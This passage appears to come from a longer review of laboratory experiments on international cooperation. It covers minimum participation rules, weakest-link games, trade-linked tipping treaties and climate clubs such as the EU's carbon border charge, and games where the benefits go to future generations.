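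The strict rule may also work less well in larger groups. If 87 percent of players were willing to join, everyone in a group of four would join 57 percent of the time, but everyone in a group of twelve would join only 19 percent of the time.

### Letting the group choose the minimum

Countries usually negotiate a treaty's minimum participation rule themselves. The Kyoto Protocol required at least 55 parties that together accounted for 55 percent of 1990 emissions, while a treaty to protect the north-east Atlantic required all the parties concerned. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice's *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* shows in a theoretical model that countries with an incentive to free-ride can still agree to such a rule, even if the resulting coalition leaves some of them out.

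McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, ran an experiment with 72 students in twelve groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, players first voted on the minimum number of members the coalition needed to form, and could see how the others intended to vote. The number with the most votes became the requirement. Players then decided one by one whether to join, knowing the earlier choices. If the coalition formed, each member gave up 10 points, and each member's contribution earned every player an average of 4.5 points.

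In half of the groups, all six gifts were valuable. A coalition of all six players gave each player an average of 27 points, compared with 10 if no coalition formed. In the other groups, only the first three gifts were valuable. A coalition of three was best for the group as a whole, giving members an average of 13.5 points and outsiders 23.5. Adding the other three players would leave the original members no better off and give the newcomers 10 points less each.

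| | All six gifts valuable | Only three gifts valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Best coalition size | 6 | 3 |
| Rounds in which groups chose this size as the minimum | 72% | 49% |
| Success rate of those coalitions | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds with a coalition of any size | 85% | 47.5% |
| Possible gain from cooperation achieved | 80% | 32% |

When only three gifts were valuable, groups still set the minimum at six in 26 percent of rounds. Many players apparently preferred a wasteful agreement to one that let half the group free-ride. When groups did choose a minimum of three, the coalition failed in 31 of 59 rounds. In 18 of these failures, the player whose refusal blocked the coalition had voted for a minimum of three.

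McEvoy and colleagues explain that someone who strongly dislikes being worse off than others may vote for a three-member coalition in the hope of being an outsider, then refuse to join it. For a player with average returns, joining adds 3.5 points but leaves the player 10 points behind each outsider. In the model of inequality aversion described earlier, this player would refuse if *α* were above 0.58. But the same six people played together for 20 rounds, so some may have refused so that others would have to take the less profitable role in later rounds.

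McEvoy and colleagues also argue that choosing a minimum improves cooperation when everyone needs to join. Their groups earned 87.5 percent of the highest possible total, which they compare with an efficiency of 60.5 percent in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures seem to measure different things. The first includes the points players would have had without cooperating, while the second matches the average share of the possible gain from cooperation in Kosfeld and colleagues' results. By the first measure, Kosfeld and colleagues' groups earned about 82 percent. As a share of the possible gain, McEvoy and colleagues' groups achieved 80 percent, compared with 51 and 70 percent at the two returns Kosfeld and colleagues used. Choosing a minimum may well have helped, but visible voting and one-by-one decisions may have helped too.

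### When members can cheat

In all these experiments, members of an agreement could not break it. If they can, the agreement needs a penalty. A member who secretly keeps one point gains 1 − *a*, where *a* is the return, so the expected fine must be at least that large:

chance of detection × fine per point ≥ 1 − *a*

With Detemple and Kosfeld's returns, a certain fine of 0.4 points per point withheld would offset the gain from withholding in a group of four, but a group of twelve would need a fine of 0.8. If the chance of detection were only one half, these fines would have to double. Members of a larger group may also have less reason to investigate, because each cheat harms them less individually. Withholding 10 points costs each other member 6 points in a group of four and 2 in a group of twelve.

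In a group of twelve, an organisation needs at least six members to be profitable if enforcement costs 1 point per member, and at least eight if it costs 5 points. In theory, self-interested players form the smallest profitable organisation, so expensive enforcement can produce a larger organisation and more contributions. But it also requires more volunteers, any one of whom may cast a veto.

Kosfeld and colleagues' groups behaved much the same when members could withhold points and pay a fine, so there is little sign that cheating matters much when detection is certain. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) studied enforcement in a similar game in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, and McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund put average efficiency in that study at 57.9 percent. The games are too different to attribute the gap between this figure and other results to cheating.

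### One commitment for everyone

Players may be more willing to promise a large contribution if the same promise binds everyone else. Suppose each point contributed returns 0.3 points to each of four players. A player who gives one more point alone loses 0.7 points, but if all four must give one more point, each gains 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 points. A self-interested player therefore has a reason to propose a high contribution under a common commitment but not under an individual pledge.

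This may explain why common commitments worked better than individual ones in Schmidt and Ockenfels' 2021 experiment, even though, as Detemple and Kosfeld note, the four players in each group had different endowments and gained different amounts from the public good.

However, equal increases in contributions benefit a player only if the player's return exceeds 1/*n*, which limits how unequal the players can be. If one of the four has a return of 0.2, that player loses 0.2 points whenever everyone gives one more point, and has no selfish reason to support any such increase. The group may have to let that player give less or compensate them in some other way.

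### When the lowest effort counts

Sometimes a group's success depends entirely on the member who does least. In 1983, the economist Hirshleifer illustrated these weakest-link problems with a circular island where each citizen maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Disease control and airport security can have the same structure, and restraint in AI development may too.

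In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) studied this problem with 272 students in Innsbruck, divided into 34 groups of eight. Each round, players chose an effort level from 1 to 7.

payoff = 60 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 130. A player who chooses 6 instead earns 120, so nobody gains by doing less than the others. Choosing 7 is risky because a player who does so earns only 10 if anyone else chooses 1, while choosing 1 guarantees 70. In a riskier version, every player who chose more than the lowest effort earned nothing.

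All groups played ten rounds without an organisation. For the next ten rounds, half the groups could form an organisation and the other half continued as before. As in Detemple and Kosfeld's game, players volunteered and then had to confirm the organisation unanimously. Each member proposed an effort level, and the lowest proposal bound all members. Outsiders chose their own effort at the same time.

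| Last ten rounds | Ordinary game, no organisation | Ordinary game, organisation possible | Riskier game, no organisation | Riskier game, organisation possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 2.1 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Lowest effort | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The option to form an organisation clearly helped in the ordinary game (p = 0.01 for the lowest effort). The evidence from the riskier game is weaker (p = 0.13), largely because one of the nine control groups chose 7 in every round. Without that group, the difference in the lowest effort is significant.

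All eight players volunteered in 49 percent of rounds in the ordinary game and 58 percent in the riskier one. In Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of eight, everyone volunteered only about 12 percent of the time. The most likely reason for the difference is that outsiders in a weakest-link game cannot profit from the members' efforts by doing less.

In the ordinary game, members confirmed 39 of 46 incomplete organisations. Vetoes were rare when outsiders had no unfair advantage, even though the group was large and the vote had to be unanimous. In the riskier game, members confirmed only 3 of 32, probably because a single outsider who chose a lower effort would leave them with nothing.

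Complete organisations removed that danger but still settled on an average effort of only about 5.6 in the ordinary game and 5.5 in the riskier one. This is puzzling because a member of a complete organisation can safely propose 7. If someone else proposes 3, everyone gives only 3, including the member who proposed 7.

Caparrós and colleagues suggest that players make mistakes, particularly when mistakes cost little. A proposal of 5 instead of 7 has no effect if another member has already proposed 4, but it holds everyone back if the others have all proposed 7. Their model correctly predicts that organisations will help without producing full cooperation, but it greatly underestimates how well groups do. With an organisation available, it predicts a lowest effort of about 1 in the last five rounds, but the actual averages were 4.4 in the ordinary game and 4.0 in the riskier one.

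## Agreements backed by trade restrictions

Outside weakest-link games, free riders profit from an agreement they have not joined, but members can offset that advantage by trading only with one another. Once enough countries have joined, an outsider loses more from reduced trade than it saves by not contributing, so every remaining country wants to join. An agreement with this property is a tipping treaty.

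### How a trade restriction creates a tipping point

In an invented example, ten countries each start with 10 units and earn 2 from trading with each of the other nine, so each has 28 if there is no treaty. A country that joins the treaty cuts its pollution at a cost of 6. The cut is worth 1 to each of the ten countries, including the one that makes it, so joining costs a country a net 5. In the last two columns, members and outsiders do not trade with each other.

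| Other countries that have joined | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, trade restricted | Stay out, trade restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 28 | 5 | 28 |
| 5 | 28 | 33 | 20 | 23 |
| 6 | 29 | 34 | 23 | 22 |
| 9 | 32 | 37 | 32 | 19 |

With free trade, a country is always 5 units better off outside the treaty. With the trade restriction, the better choice depends on how many other countries have joined. A country that joins gets 5 units if it is the only member, plus 3 for each other member (1 from that member's pollution cut and 2 from trade with it). A country that stays out gets 28 units if no one has joined, minus 1 for each member, because it gains 1 from the member's pollution cut but loses 2 in trade. The tipping point is between five and six other members, so a country does better staying out if five or fewer others have joined and better joining if six or more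 have.

There are now two equilibria, one in which nobody joins and each country has 28, and one in which all ten join and each has 32. A treaty stuck below its tipping point leaves every country worse off than if nobody had joined. With five members, for example, each member has 17 and each outsider 23. A minimum participation rule removes this danger. If the treaty takes effect only when six countries have signed, early signatories lose nothing while they wait, and once it does, the other four gain by joining.

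Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, derive the tipping point for *n* identical countries when outsiders retaliate against the members' tariffs:

tipping point = (*n* − 1)/2 + net cost of contributing / (2 × gain from free trade with one partner)

In the invented example, the tipping point is 9/2 + 5/4 = 5.75. It is always more than half the number of other countries, so a country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not is safer staying out. If trade is worth too little compared with the cost of contributing, the tipping point exceeds *n* − 1 and the restriction cannot help.

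The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that a "climate club" of countries with a common carbon tax should impose tariffs on all other countries, and he assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a country gains by taxing imports from a partner that does not retaliate, so under Nordhaus's assumption joining can benefit even the first member. But they argue that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because countries refrain from tariffs only when they expect their partners to do the same.

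Barrett and Dannenberg's main real-world example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals called CFCs. It bans parties from trading CFCs, and products that contain them, with non-parties. It also had a minimum participation rule. They cite a 2015 analysis by Wagner, who found that the trade restriction led some countries to join because others already had. But nobody can observe how the treaty would have fared without the ban, which is one reason to test trade restrictions in a laboratory.

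A trade penalty also does not depend on where a catastrophe threshold lies, so it could in principle keep countries in an agreement when uncertainty about the threshold leaves them too little selfish reason to contribute. The trade experiments described here did not test this.

### A better goal or a safer one

Arrangements that create a tipping point may be less efficient than agreeing to contribute. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015; journal version 2017) tested whether players would accept this loss of efficiency. They recruited 300 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of five. In each round, a player either contributed or did not, and earned tokens worth €0.10 each.

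| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Prisoners' dilemma: keep | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Efficient tipping game: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Efficient tipping game: keep | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Costly tipping game: contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Costly tipping game: keep | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

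In both tipping games, free riders gain nothing from other players' contributions, as if a trade penalty exactly cancelled the benefit. A player earns more by contributing once at least two others contribute in the efficient game, or at least three in the costly game. Each contributor in the costly game loses 2 tokens, so when everyone contributes, each player earns 8 instead of 10.

Twenty groups chose between the prisoners' dilemma and the efficient tipping game, and another 20 between the prisoners' dilemma and the costly tipping game. Each group voted four times by simple majority and played the winning game for five rounds after each vote. Everyone could see how the others had voted.

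| Vote | Groups choosing the efficient tipping game | Groups choosing the costly tipping game | Average earnings in the costly tipping game | Average earnings of groups that rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 0% | None played it | 7.0 |
| Second | 100% | 10% | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Third | 100% | 20% | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 100% | 45% | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Every group that was offered the efficient game had adopted it by the second vote, and these groups soon contributed everything. Among the groups offered the costly game, none chose it at first and half never tried it, although contributions in the prisoners' dilemma fell from 39 percent in the first five rounds to 10 percent in the last five.

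Their initial choice of the prisoners' dilemma was more reasonable than it looks. Average earnings in that game are 5 tokens plus 5 times the share of players who contribute, so they exceed the 8 tokens available in the costly game if more than 60 percent contribute. In the first round 62 percent did, but the players were wrong to expect this to last. Groups that cooperated relatively well in the prisoners' dilemma were more likely to choose it again, so moderate success kept them from switching to a better game.

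Many players blamed the people in their group instead of the incentives. In groups that never tried the costly tipping game, 82 percent of players would have recommended the prisoners' dilemma to a new group. A typical player wished the newcomers "a more cooperative group than the one I had". Only 38 percent of players in these groups strongly expected others to contribute in the tipping game, compared with 84 percent in groups that had tried it, though all players answered after playing.

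Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that groups that stayed in the prisoners' dilemma would "almost certainly" have done better by switching to the tipping game. Because groups chose their own game, those that switched may have differed from the rest. Comparing only players who voted for the prisoners' dilemma reduces this problem. In the last phase, these players earned an average of 7.3 tokens in groups that chose the tipping game and 5.6 in groups that chose the prisoners' dilemma.

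The results were less favourable when the experimenters imposed the costly tipping game. In a further 20 groups, everyone had to play five rounds of each game before the first vote. Five groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game, and none of them chose it afterwards. Across all 20 groups, average earnings in these compulsory rounds were about 6.5 tokens in the tipping game and 7 in the prisoners' dilemma. Voting probably helps because a player who votes for the tipping game signals an intention to contribute. Without that signal, groups can fail to reach the tipping point and then reject the game in later votes.

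Experience with both games may have made groups more willing to choose the tipping game. Of the 20 groups with compulsory experience, 15 chose it in at least one of their two votes. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this with the first two votes of the 20 groups without such experience, 2 of which chose it at least once, but those groups had played fewer rounds by then. In their third and fourth votes, when they had played as many rounds, 10 of the 20 chose it at least once, and the difference from 15 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

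In other experiments, people have overcome such reluctance. Dal Bó and colleagues let players vote for a rule that lowered all payoffs but made cooperation the best choice whatever others did. By the fifth vote, only 2 of 20 groups still played the prisoners' dilemma. The games differ in other ways, but a rule that works without players having to trust each other is probably easier to accept than one with a tipping point.

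Barrett and Dannenberg see the same reluctance in efforts to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea. For more than fifty years, negotiators tried to limit discharges directly. In the 1970s they switched to a treaty, MARPOL, that requires tankers to keep oil separate from ballast water. This was more expensive, but ports could enforce it by refusing entry to tankers that did not comply, and once enough ports did, shipowners had reason to adopt the standard. The Montreal Protocol resembles the efficient tipping game more closely, because it restricted CFCs without prescribing a particular substitute.

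### Who decides to link trade and cooperation

In Barrett and Dannenberg's next experiment, groups decided whether to link trade to contributions. They recruited 600 students at two German universities, again in groups of five. Without the link, players kept their gains from trade whether or not they contributed, and each earned 3 tokens more by not contributing. With the link, contributors traded only with contributors, and non-contributors traded only among themselves.

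| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trade gains: contribute | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Large trade gains: keep | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Small trade gains: contribute | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Small trade gains: keep | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

When trade gains are large, a player earns more by contributing if at least three of the four others do, but when the gains are small, all four others must contribute. Full cooperation earns each player the same amount with or without the link to trade, but partial cooperation earns them far less with it. For example, if trade gains are large and two of the five players contribute, the contributors earn 7 tokens each and the others earn 15. Without the link, they would earn 16 and 21.

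After five rounds without the link, groups voted four times, playing five rounds after each vote. In some groups, a single vote was enough to impose the link on everyone, as when one country acts unilaterally. Other groups were in effect forming a treaty with a minimum participation rule, and the link needed three votes when trade gains were large or four when they were small. If it passed, everyone who had voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds, while those who had voted against it could still choose whether to contribute.

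The next table shows average earnings over the 20 rounds after the first vote, calculated from the results for each phase. The averages include groups that did not adopt the link.

| Trade gains and voting rule | Groups linked after first vote | Groups linked after last vote | Contributions in linked groups | Average earnings, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, one vote enough | 80% | 80% | 85–94% | 20.3 |
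| Large, binding majority | 50% | 95% | 98–100% | 21.0 |
| Small, one vote enough | 100% | 75% | 58–72% | 11.4 |
| Small, binding majority | 40% | 75% | 97–100% | 12.4 |

Groups adopted the link sooner when members could decide unilaterally, but it was less reliable than when adoption required a binding majority. With small trade gains, all 20 unilateral groups tried the link, and fewer than half coordinated successfully. After a failure, groups either kept the link and failed again or abandoned it in 15 of 18 cases. In groups that needed a majority, almost everyone contributed once the link was adopted. These groups earned significantly more than the unilateral groups when trade gains were small, but the difference with large gains could be due to chance.

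Players may have hesitated to vote for a binding agreement because they had to think through what the others would do to see its advantage. If too few others voted for it, those who voted for it lost nothing, and if enough did, even players who had voted against it had a selfish reason to contribute. But a player who expects the others to choose at random, with or without the link, will prefer to reject it and keep their money. Players who never experienced the link under the binding rule reported similar expectations of others with and without it, whereas those who had experienced it expected more contributions with it. Again, it is unclear whether expectations shaped the votes or the reverse.

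Barrett and Dannenberg conclude in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), the published version of the study, that success requires a majority both to agree and to commit. The evidence that commitment is necessary is fairly good. In another 40 groups, a majority decided but nobody had to contribute, and these groups did no better than those in which one vote was enough. The earlier version of the study had no treatment that combined commitment with unilateral decisions, so its results cannot show whether the majority rule is also necessary.

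Under the experiment's rules, trade was also free whenever a group rejected the link, so Barrett and Dannenberg avoid calling the failures trade wars. Real disputes could continue after countries drop the policy that caused them, and countries would then lose more from a failed attempt than these players did.

### When penalties cost more than they gain

In the linked games, contributors avoided trade losses if everyone cooperated. Casari and Tavoni tested a climate club in which penalties were costly to impose and outsiders could retaliate. They divided 315 students in Bologna into groups of one small, one medium and one large player, who played 30 rounds. Each player had 12 points per round to keep or contribute. Full cooperation would have raised average earnings from 12 points to 18.

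Players in the club version could contribute, keep their points, or choose a treaty. Those who chose the treaty contributed only if at least one other player chose it too, and they had to punish anyone who kept their points. The punisher lost 1 point, and the punished player lost 2 points if large, 5 if medium and 8 if small. Players who kept their points could decide in advance to retaliate on the same terms against anyone who punished them.

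| | No club or penalties | Penalties only | Climate club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions made | 44% | 51% | 56% |
| Earnings before penalties | 14.8 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| Earnings after penalties | 14.8 | 13.6 | 13.7 |

The club probably raised contributions (p = 0.07), but it lowered final earnings (p = 0.03). The additional cooperation raised earnings by 0.6 points per player per round, while penalties and retaliation reduced them by 1.6. Casari and Tavoni report that cooperation rose by about 22 percentage points, but this figure includes players who offered to contribute if others did and then had no partner. Actual contributions rose by 13 percentage points.

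Sixty percent of players who kept their points chose to retaliate if punished. Small players' average earnings dropped from 15.3 points without a club to 12.8 with one, while large players' earnings rose slightly, from 14.3 to 14.7. If both other players punished a large player, it lost 4 points, compared with 16 for a small player. Punishment was therefore a weaker threat to powerful outsiders, although a real agreement may need them more.

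Casari and Tavoni intended their design as a stress test. An important difference from the linked games is that two of the three players could form a club whether or not the third then had good reason to join. In Barrett and Dannenberg's binding agreements, the link took effect only when enough players had committed that contributing became the best choice for everyone else. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups seldom had to carry out the penalty, whereas Casari and Tavoni's players in Bologna did so repeatedly.

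Rewards might help a group reach the tipping point before it uses penalties. In the mathematical model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy is to reward contributors while cooperation is low and switch to punishing free riders once cooperation reaches a certain level. Rewards avoid the losses that early members of a trade-restricting treaty would suffer, but somebody has to pay for them, and the model does not show how to persuade countries to do so.

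### Carbon charges at the border

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which entered its definitive phase in January 2026, is the closest existing policy to a climate club. It charges importers of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser for the carbon emitted in making them. The charge is meant to match the carbon price that European producers pay, so it is milder than the general tariff Nordhaus proposed. But it still gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves.

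Evidence on whether countries will respond to trade restrictions comes largely from simulations. Researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) modelled trade among 43 countries with a European carbon price of $100 per tonne (PIK, *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally*). Without a border charge, Europe's emissions fell by 505 million tonnes a year, but increases elsewhere reduced the global cut to 305 million. A border charge could make the global cut 73 percent larger than under European climate policy alone, partly by drawing other countries into carbon pricing (Down To Earth, *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders*). The model assumes that governments respond to their economic interests, but players in the tipping games often failed to do so.

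A club's size also affects how much it can cut emissions. The Harvard-China Project's *Carbon-Pricing Clubs Could Cut Global Emissions* (2026) describes a study in which a club of only the European Union and the United States would do little to reduce global emissions. In *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), the think tank Bruegel reports early signs that the European Union's carbon border charge is spreading carbon pricing, but warns that poorer trading partners need support. ICAS, a research institute that studies US-China relations, warns that resistance to the charge could lead to retaliation and weaken both trade and climate cooperation.

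Governments can try to make such charges fairer without abolishing them. The review *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma* discusses lower charges for vulnerable countries, and money or technology to help them adapt, which the revenue could fund. Lower charges weaken a country's incentive to adopt a carbon price, whereas financial help can leave that incentive in place. Casari and Tavoni's small players had no such help, and the points they lost in penalties went to nobody.

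## Benefits that arrive later or go to other people

A trade penalty hurts immediately, but the benefits of cutting emissions may take decades to arrive and will largely go to people not yet born. In almost all the games described so far, players whose cooperation succeeded received their reward at the end of the session. Long-term problems add obstacles, which experiments often mix together. People may value a reward less if they have to wait for it or if it goes to someone else, and damage from earlier decisions may build up until restraint seems pointless.

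### Cash tomorrow, cash in seven weeks, or oak trees

In 1995 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people living today would have to pay for protecting the climate, while future generations would benefit. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013), Jennifer Jacquet, Milinski and colleagues tested how much this weakens cooperation. They used the standard collective-risk game, with €40 per player and a target of €120, but let players keep whatever they had not given. Each player also had a separate €45, which the group had a 90 percent chance of losing if it missed the target.

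Some players would receive the €45 the next day and others after seven weeks. For the rest, the researchers would spend the money on planting oak trees, which absorb carbon dioxide for decades. The table gives the results from the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) and from a later experiment with 180 people in Western Australia, reported in Hurlstone, Price and colleagues' *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2020).

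| Use of the 45 euros or dollars | Groups that succeeded, 2013 | Average total, 2013 | Groups that succeeded, 2020 | Average total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 | 9 of 10 | $117 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trees | 0 of 11 | €57 | 2 of 10 | $77 |
| Trees, with persuasive messages | Not tested | Not tested | 7 of 10 | $105 |

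(A 2016 review by Hurlstone and colleagues gives a success rate of 36 percent for the seven-week version, which would be 4 of 11 groups.)

The evidence that waiting reduced cooperation is weak, because the difference between 7 and 4 successes in 10 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Impatience also should not have removed the reason to cooperate. A player who gives a fair share keeps €20 and gets the €45, while one who gives nothing keeps €40 and has a 10 percent chance of the €45. Giving is better for anyone who values €45 in seven weeks at more than about €22 today.

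The trees had a much clearer effect. If players reached the target by giving equal shares, each now kept €20, compared with €40 if nobody gave anything, so even the group as a whole had no selfish reason to reach it. Players still gave nearly €10 each on average, and one group contributed €116 in total, according to Jacquet in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

But the tree version changed several things at once. The benefit came decades later, went to strangers, was spread over many more people and took the form of trees instead of cash. Someone who would gladly have given another person €45 might have seen little value in a few oaks. Paying the cash to a stranger the next day would have isolated the effect of changing the recipient.

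In the version with messages, players read short texts before rounds 1, 4 and 7. One was about their own mortality, another about the powerlessness of future generations, and another about the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War. The texts also told players that they had a responsibility to protect the climate. The rise from 2 successes to 7 is promising, though not quite significant by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.07). Groups in the other versions read no texts, so some players may have given more because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

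### Groups that inherit from one another

Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), designed a game in which restraint benefits only other people. Five people, recruited online, form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for a new group of five. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. Each generation has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, so the pool yields 250 units on average if every generation takes 50, compared with 100 if the first generation takes everything.

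A player's earnings don't depend on what others in the same generation take, and a selfish player takes 20 units. Yet 68 percent of players took 10 or less. This did not save the pools, because one person who takes 20 leaves 30 for the other four, and the pool is lost if each of them takes a fair 10. Only 4 of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a full pool. Two had one in the third generation, and none did in the fourth.

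In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. The next table shows why, assuming that moderate players want exactly 10 units, the rest want more, and all decide independently.

| Chance that a generation preserves the pool | 68% of players are moderate | 88% of players are moderate |
|---|---|---|
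| Each player decides alone, so all five must be moderate | 15% | 53% |
| The median decides, so three must be moderate | 81% | 99% |

Without voting, 68 percent of players were moderate, compared with 88 percent with voting. Most of the improvement therefore came from the voting rule, which let three moderate players overrule two greedy ones. The rest came from more players choosing to be moderate, probably because they no longer had to fear that someone else would make their sacrifice useless.

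Unlike in an ordinary public goods game, selfish players here would vote to take everything, so the rule works only if most voters care about later groups. Voters also responded more to how much they had to give up than to the chance that anyone would benefit. Lowering the safe total by 10 units reduced the proportion of pools that survived by about 15 percentage points, while lowering the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points reduced it by about 5.

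Voting can also help a majority use up a resource. In *Collective choice fosters sustainable resource management in the presence of asymmetric opportunities*, the same group managed a resource for six periods and had no reason to preserve it in the last. Groups took more than was sustainable whether they decided individually, by the median rule or by majority vote. In the final period, 5 groups emptied the resource under individual choice, 12 under the median rule and 15 under majority voting.

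### When the vote binds only some players

Hauser and colleagues then let only three of the five players vote, and each of the three took the median of their proposals. The other two took whatever they liked, without knowing the result of the vote. If both took 20 units, the three voters could safely take only 10 in total. A moderate majority of voters could no longer restrain the heaviest users, so moderate voters again had reason to fear that their restraint would achieve nothing.

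Partial voting preserved significantly fewer pools than full voting. To simulate longer games, the researchers repeatedly drew at random from players' actual decisions. After 15 generations, 84 percent of the simulated pools survived under full voting and only 1.5 percent under partial voting. These figures imply that each generation preserved the pool about 99 percent of the time under full voting and about 76 percent of the time under partial voting. Partial voting was therefore much better than no voting in any one generation, but because a depleted pool could not recover, a failure rate of about one in four destroyed nearly all the pools within 15 generations.

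Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting with the Kyoto Protocol and conclude that such votes "have little power". That conclusion depends on the type of problem, because outsiders can undo what a coalition achieves when there is a sharp limit, but only free-ride on it in a linear public goods game. The experimenters also decided who had to obey the vote, but countries that want to use the most of a resource have the least reason to accept a binding majority vote.

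### Punishing people for harming later groups

Many global problems lack an authority that could enforce a majority decision, so Lohse and Waichman (2020) tested whether members of a generation could discipline one another instead. Their paper, *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, reports an experiment with 420 students at two German universities. Each session had four groups of three.

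Each member of the first group received €10. If the three gave up at least €15 in total, the second group received the same amount and faced the same choice, and so did the third group if the second gave enough. The fourth group made no decision, but its members received €5 each if the third group gave enough. In about half of the sessions, players could see what the others in their group had given and pay €1 to take €3 from one of them, up to twice per person.

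| | No punishment | Punishment possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 17 | 18 |
| Second group received money | 5 | 10 |
| Third group received money | 2 | 5 |
| Fourth group received money | 0 | 3 |
| Players who gave at least €5 | 68% | 79% |

Self-interested players would never punish, because each group decides only once and the punisher gets nothing back. Even so, 42 percent of players in first groups that missed the target paid to punish someone. More than 90 percent of the players who gave a reason for punishing mentioned fairness to later groups.

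The threat of punishment changed individual behaviour only slightly, but a small change can matter a lot when everyone must contribute. If all three players must give €5 for the group to succeed, raising the share who do so from 68 to 79 percent increases the group's chance of success from 31 to 49 percent.

Lohse and Waichman report that 33 percent of later groups received money when punishment was possible, compared with 14 percent when it was not (p = 0.018). But this test treats every later group as independent, although the third group can receive money only if the second does. If each session is counted once, the second group received money in 10 of 18 sessions with punishment and 5 of 17 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Average earnings did not rise significantly either, because players spent much of the gain on punishment. Peer punishment may help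 later generations, but it did far less for them than full voting did.

### Indifference or distrust

Groups may fail later generations because their members do not care about the future or because they do not trust one another. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations in an experiment with 260 participants. In one version, a single player controlled a pool of 60 units, which refilled if the player took no more than 30. In the other, three players shared an identical pool and could each take up to 20 units.

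About 97 percent of lone players preserved the pool. In groups of three, only 70 percent of players took a fair share or less when deciding for the first generation, and 76 percent did when deciding for later ones. From these rates, Bayle and colleagues calculate that a pool would last an average of 4.7 generations out of five with lone players and 1.7 with groups. Pools would last somewhat longer in practice, because some players took much less than their share and made up for those who took more.

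In their model, a player who takes less accepts a certain loss for a benefit that depends on the others. The player holds back if

weight given to the future × confidence in the others ≥ a cutoff

The cutoff is 0.25 when taking 10 units is enough to save the pool, and 0.33 when the other players take more and leave room for only 5. A player who gives the future a fairly high weight of 0.5 would therefore take a fair share if the others are at least 50% likely to do the same, while a player alone does not need to consider what others will do.

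The experiment is good evidence that people often fail later generations despite caring about them, but distrust is only one possible reason. As Bayle and colleagues acknowledge, some players may have taken more hoping the others would hold back. Participants also chose an amount for each position in the sequence before learning their own, which may have led them to think about the people who came later. This procedure applied to both versions, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but it may have raised the 97 percent.

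### Damage that accumulates

Pollution can also harm the same people for a long time. In *Carbon is forever*, Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2018) studied this with 180 participants in Bologna, who played in groups of four. In every round, each player chose to emit from 1 to 18 units. Emissions earned money for the emitter but harmed the whole group. After each round the game had a 92 percent chance of continuing, so it lasted 12.5 rounds on average.

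A unit of emissions caused the same total damage in every version, but over different periods. In one version, the group lost 33.4 points at once. In another, it lost 2.67 points in that round and in every later one, for an average total of 33.4 (2.67 × 12.5). In a third, pollution halved after each round. In every version, the group did best if each player emitted 3 units, while self-interested players who ignored what happened in earlier rounds would each emit 12.

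Average emissions were 9.4 units with immediate damage, 8.8 with halving and 8.5 with permanent damage, and the differences were not significant. But behaviour changed more over time when damage was permanent. Players began by emitting about 2 units less than those who faced immediate damage, then emitted more as pollution accumulated. They may have judged from the level of pollution whether cooperation was working, and stopped cooperating when the level rose too high. Emitting more as pollution rose was a mistake for the group, because each extra unit did the same harm at every level of pollution. The pattern needs confirmation, because each version had only three sessions and players changed groups within a session.

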